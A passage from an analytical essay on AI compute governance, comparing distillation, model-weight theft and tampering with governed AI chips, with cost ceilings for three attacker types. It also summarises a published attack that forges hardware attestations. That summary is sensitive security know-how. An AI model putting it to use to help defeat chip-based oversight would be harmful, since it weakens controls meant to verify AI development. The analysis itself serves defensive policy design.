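Further training can have the same effect as extra size. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that models trained on the answers of specialist models performed slightly below those specialists, and that RL then effectively closed the gap. A developer could continue the RL past that point. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

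K3 may have surpassed one of the models it learned from, too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and worse than Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own tests. Anthropic says that Moonshot collected answers mainly from Opus models, but did not say how many came from version 4.8. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in a blind test preferred K3 to Fable 5 for front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. This is weaker evidence that K3 surpassed a model it learned from, because Fable 5 appeared shortly before K3 and may have contributed very little to its training.

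In most of these cases the student had an advantage that didn't come from the teacher's answers, such as more parameters or its own RL training. A follower that only imitates the teacher will usually end up a little behind it, so overtaking the teacher requires additional compute.

### The measurement nobody has published

A developer could measure how much compute distillation saves by training the same base model twice, once with a frontier teacher's answers and once without. The developer would keep adding compute to the version trained without them until both performed equally well on a broad set of new tests. The saving would be the larger compute total divided by the smaller. Each total should include the compute used in experiments to make that training recipe work.

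*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small-scale version of the comparison, without the extra compute. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 3 per cent on school mathematics problems after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on reasoning from small or mid-sized models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On harder problems it scored 11 per cent without the reasoning and 12 to 16 per cent with it. Before either kind of training, the model scored below 1 per cent on the school problems, which is suspiciously low, so part of the large gain on them may have come from learning to set out an answer.

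A third version should learn from the best open-weight teacher. If it did nearly as well as the version taught by a closed model, cutting off access to closed models would preserve very little of American developers' lead. Millidge and Interconnected both expect a cut-off to be a minor or temporary setback, but neither has tested this.

The Chinese developers accused of distillation probably have the data to run this experiment but little reason to publish the result. An American developer could run it by training one of its older base models on the outputs of its current best model, using only what a customer can see through the API.

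## How strong tamper resistance should be for three kinds of attacker

The amount of tamper resistance worth paying for depends on who wants to unlock the chips and why. The three attackers compared here are a criminal group that wants one capable model for a narrow purpose, a company that wants to keep its models close to the frontier, and a state that needs an enormous amount of compute. As before, developing an attack on the chips costs $50 million (F), and unlocking each chip costs another $2,000 (m).

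The other inputs are also assumptions:

| Assumed input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an ungoverned chip | $40,000 | $30,000 to $80,000 |
| Cost of stealing a frontier model's weights | $20 million | $20 million to $200 million |
| Cost of data for narrow distillation | $1.7 million | $0.2 million to $1.7 million |
| Chips the group needs to adapt and run a model | 64 | 8 to 64 |
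| Chips the company needs if it distils | 10,000 | 6,700 to 20,000 |
| Chips the state needs | 100,000 | not varied |

The lowest chip price is based on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which uses a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100. The price of smuggled or otherwise ungoverned chips is a guess, so the differences between the three attackers are more reliable than the dollar figures.

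### One model for a narrow purpose

The group can start with an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a stronger model's answers. With $1.7 million of data and 64 ungoverned chips, this costs about $4.3 million. If the 64 chips cost $80,000 each, the total rises to $6.8 million. If the group needs only eight chips and can find its prompts for free, the total falls to about $0.5 million.

To get its model by tampering, the group would have to spend $70 million unlocking 10,000 chips and then, by the earlier example's estimate, another $30 million training a model from scratch. Distillation would be much cheaper even if the chips had no tamper resistance. The ceiling is therefore at most $4.3 million, and zero once training costs are included.

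A distilled model may not be good enough. Stealing a frontier model and running it on 64 chips would cost $22.6 million, which is less than training alone would cost. But RAND puts the budget of a criminal group's operation at around $1 million, so such a group probably can't afford theft either. It is more likely to settle for the best model it can download.

Tamper resistance has a small role if the group already has a model and only wants to run it on 64 locked chips. The same number of ungoverned chips would cost $2.6 million, so the group would have no reason to spend more than that on unlocking. If an attack cost $3 million to develop, the group would look elsewhere for compute, even if unlocking each chip afterwards were free.

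### Staying close to the frontier

Suppose the company needs 20,000 chips to develop its models without help, and distillation halves that number. This reduction is larger than the 25 per cent in the earlier hypothetical example, but within the "several times" reduction that Epoch AI considers possible.

The company can distil whether it unlocks its chips or buys ungoverned ones, so the price of the answers doesn't affect that choice. It can unlock 10,000 chips for $70 million or buy 10,000 ungoverned ones for $400 million. That $400 million is the ceiling, half of what it would be without distillation. The ceiling could be as low as $200 million if distillation saves two-thirds of the chips and ungoverned ones cost $30,000 each. If the company keeps using all 20,000 chips to train better models, and ungoverned ones cost $80,000 each, the ceiling is $1.6 billion.

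Distillation lowers the highest useful value of one part of the break cost, F, much more than that of the other part, m. With m at $2,000, the highest useful F falls from $760 million to $380 million. With F at $50 million, the highest useful m falls only from $37,500 to $35,000. A designer who expects companies to distil should therefore still make each chip hard to unlock.

The most the company would pay to unlock chips is lower if it doesn't own any locked ones yet. If locked chips cost $30,000 and ungoverned ones $40,000, buying locked chips saves only $10,000 each, so the company would pay at most $100 million to unlock 10,000 of them.

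Some companies can also choose to obey the rules. Ansari argues that tampering only has to cost commercial firms more than compliance. If reporting and delays cost a company $1,000 per chip, it can run 10,000 chips legally for an extra $10 million, so breaking the protections doesn't need to cost more than that. This argument doesn't apply to a company that no regulator would license, such as one under sanctions.

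### Compute on a vast scale

The state wants to run a model on a whole population's messages or train a new frontier model in secret. Either way it needs 100,000 chips, which it can unlock for $250 million. Buying that many ungoverned chips would cost $4 billion, or between $3 billion and $8 billion depending on chip prices.

Weight theft and distillation barely affect this ceiling, because neither supplies the compute for mass surveillance, and a state racing to train a frontier model would probably use every chip it has. The ceiling might be lower for a state with its own chip industry if it can make enough chips cheaply.

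The state may also be unable to buy 100,000 ungoverned chips, especially without anyone noticing. If it can find only 20,000, its plan requires unlocking the other 80,000, and every extra dollar of m costs it $80,000. The price of ungoverned chips then doesn't limit how strong tamper resistance should be, because the state can't buy more of them.

Even where the ceiling is high, it may be impossible to build a chip strong enough to reach it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures. Ansari thinks states could not economically attack thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried that they would insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which could unlock a whole production run and make m almost zero.

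### Which changes matter most

The next table varies the main inputs, mostly one at a time. It assumes that the company distils through an API but doesn't break into other companies. The group's figures leave out the $30 million it would need for training if it tampered.

| Change | Group's ceiling | Company's ceiling | State's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.3 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
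| Stealing weights costs $200 million | $4.3 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
| Nobody can distil | $22.6 million | $800 million | $4 billion |
| Both of these | $203 million | $800 million | $4 billion |
| Ungoverned chips cost $80,000 | $6.8 million | $800 million | $8 billion |
| No ungoverned chips at any price | None on F | None | None |

Making theft ten times as expensive changes none of the ceilings, because the group already has a cheaper route and the other two attackers need compute. The group's ceiling rises only if distillation is also impossible, in which case it becomes $203 million, or $173 million after subtracting training costs.

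Blocking distillation doubles the company's ceiling. But a company willing to steal weights could use the stolen model as its teacher and would still need only about 10,000 chips. Blocking distillation is also much harder than the table implies, because both the group and the company can distill open-weight models.

Removing every other source of chips has the largest effect, because theft and distillation then set no upper limit on F. But no government could realistically keep 64 chips from a determined group, which might also use consumer graphics chips or licensed ones. Preventing a state from secretly buying 100,000 chips is more plausible. Limits on supply are therefore most useful against states, where tamper resistance already matters most.

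If the company or the state could steal the regulator's signing key for $20 million, it would pay no more than that to attack the chips, so the ceilings would be much lower. Petrie's precautions to protect the key are therefore worth paying for before any expensive enclosure.

### What it costs to break trusted hardware today

Nobody has measured the cost of breaking a licensed AI chip, since the licence scheme is still a proposal. The closest evidence comes from trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected parts of processors that confidential computing relies on. A TEE can sign an attestation, a statement that shows an outsider which hardware and software a computer is using. A governed chip could use similar statements to report its location or work.

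In October 2025, researchers published an attack on the TEEs in current server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they built, which monitors the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They built it with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The attack extracted the secret key used to authenticate a fully updated Intel server's attestations, which let Chuang and colleagues sign false ones. They also used a genuine attestation from another computer to pass the check for Nvidia's Confidential Computing while running the work without any protection. Ansari considers Nvidia's technology the most relevant existing TEE for AI governance.

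The manufacturers don't claim to prevent this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's protection does not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update.

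Some operators have responded by checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre. This is sensible for a customer who rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but far less useful for a governed chip when the attacker owns the chip and controls the building.

The $1,000 covers equipment but not the researchers' time. If all six had worked on the attack for a year at a cost of $150,000 each, F would be about $0.9 million. If an attacker had to buy new equipment for every eight-chip server, it would pay about $2.2 million, including F, for 10,000 chips and $13.4 million for 100,000. These totals are less than 1 per cent of the company's and the state's ceilings. The real cost might be lower, because one stolen key can sign false attestations for other machines.

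This comparison is rough. The attack defeats a computer's proof of what it is running, so it would unlock a chip only if the chip's licence depended on that proof. A well-designed off-switch could be much harder to break. But the evidence doesn't suggest that existing protection is too strong for either of the larger attackers, so theft and distillation are not yet reasons to avoid improving it.

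Other evidence suggests that current protection is weak. Baker and colleagues found several cases of individual researchers defeating leading companies' hardware security on small budgets. They also found that companies rarely offered more than $100,000 to anyone who found even a critical hardware flaw. However, some protection has improved. For example, breaking the startup security of an up-to-date iPhone is much harder than it was in the early 2010s.

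Stronger hardware exists. When *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* came out, four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But these are specialised security processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to remove up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip.

Sealing many chips together would also make repairs harder, because opening the seal for maintenance would weaken security. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If chips are sealed together, one such failure could put them all out of use unless the designer adds spares.

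Petrie's off-switch would be cheaper to strengthen, because its security blocks take up so little of the chip. The cost of unlocking it might exceed the ceiling. If an attacker had to edit 5,000 of 10,000 blocks at an assumed $10 each, unlocking one chip would cost $50,000, more than buying an ungoverned one. The extra blocks would be wasted but would add very little to the price of the chip. However, Ansari thinks the blocks may need to be larger than Petrie expects, to fit defences against power measurements and voltage glitches.

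### Attackers can share a break

The calculations so far assume that each attacker develops its own attack. If a state spends $50 million developing one and the method leaks, the company pays only m per chip, or $20 million for 10,000 chips instead of $70 million. To keep the company's cost at $70 million, the designer would have to raise m from $2,000 to $7,000.

A leak could also help the small group. Suppose it has a model and 64 locked chips, and the published method costs $1,000 per chip. Unlocking them all would cost $64,000, far less than the $2.6 million for ungoverned chips. The group could combine this with distillation or run a model that someone else stole. A high F would have prevented this until the leak, but only m would matter afterwards.

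Some designs are especially vulnerable if attackers share what they obtain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a proposal for a chip that would lose access to the firmware it needs to operate if anyone opened its enclosure. One disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy of that firmware, which could be enough to restore every chip that an attacker had opened. Designers should consider how hard a defence would be for the second attacker to defeat, as well as the first.

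If a thief posts a stolen frontier model online, anyone can get it for free. The group could then avoid the data costs and would need only chips to run the model, so its ceiling would fall from $4.3 million to $2.6 million.

### When the chip verifies an agreement

Governed chips could also help countries check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, such as one to test every large model for dangerous abilities before widespread use. A country that wanted to cheat would need to hide some of its computation, and stealing a rival's model wouldn't do that.

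Baker and colleagues consider agreements that cover thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They leave most small-scale computing out of scope because monitoring it would intrude on consumer hardware and ordinary businesses. The group's low ceiling is therefore not an argument against a mechanism built for this purpose.

However, strengthening tamper resistance adds deterrence only until tampering is as likely to be detected as a secret data centre. A cheating country could tamper with the chips it has declared or build a secret data centre with undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would find a secret data centre 60 per cent of the time, improving the detection of tampering from 60 to 90 per cent wouldn't deter the country, because it would build the data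 centre instead. Better intelligence about secret data centres would make stronger tamper resistance useful again.

Chips for this purpose may only need to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Ansari compares them to nuclear safeguards, which aim to leave evidence that inspectors can find. A country might break a few sealed chips unnoticed, but to gain much compute it would have to break thousands while inspectors check a random sample. If it broke 1,000 chips out of 100,000 and inspectors examined 300, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one broken chip. This works only if tampering leaves visible traces and the country admits the inspectors. A country that has openly abandoned the agreement wouldn't admit them, so only chips that prevent misuse would restrain it.

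Stronger chips are also only one way to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that monitor chips from outside, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They think several independent methods could each check for violations, so an agreement need not fail if someone finds a flaw in the chips.

### What to pay for first

*Weights first* has a strong practical case. Frontier models already exist, the leading developers apparently can't keep out capable states, and nobody can recall a stolen file. Better security would be useful even if no government ever required governed chips. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. That work has far to go, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision of the requirements.

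Weight security protects only weights. It wouldn't stop the company from distilling or the state from using its chips for surveillance, and raising the price of theft didn't change any ceiling in the table. Weight security can still be a good investment because its value lies in preventing theft, whether or not it increases the useful strength of the chips' tamper resistance.

One argument for strengthening chips first is how long it would take. CNAS allows 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years for the mechanisms to become widespread, so work that began in January 2027 would have its full effect between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari also warns that governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last. The company and the state have the highest ceilings, so the finished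 chips would be useful against both.

But haste could be expensive, because manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that neglected weight security while it waited for the new chips would allow years of avoidable thefts, and the chips' protection might not work.

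Doing both would deal with more attackers than either alone. The two defences can also support each other, since a secure enclosure can keep weights encrypted and enforce a licence. But both need skilled hardware and security engineers, who are scarce, and a government that wants both still has to decide where to spend its next $10 million.

Most of the immediate money should go to protecting weights and, once a licence scheme exists, its signing keys. Chip research can start at the same time because it costs very little compared with equipping millions of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a basic system for checking a chip's workload against simple rules would take four person-years, or $1 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year. Paying outside experts to attack prototypes would also be cheap and would produce estimates of F and m,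 which nobody has now.

Governments can wait until those tests are finished to decide about expensive enclosures. By then they should also know more about how many ungoverned chips are still available. If a state could still easily buy 100,000 of them, the money would be better spent on restricting that supply.
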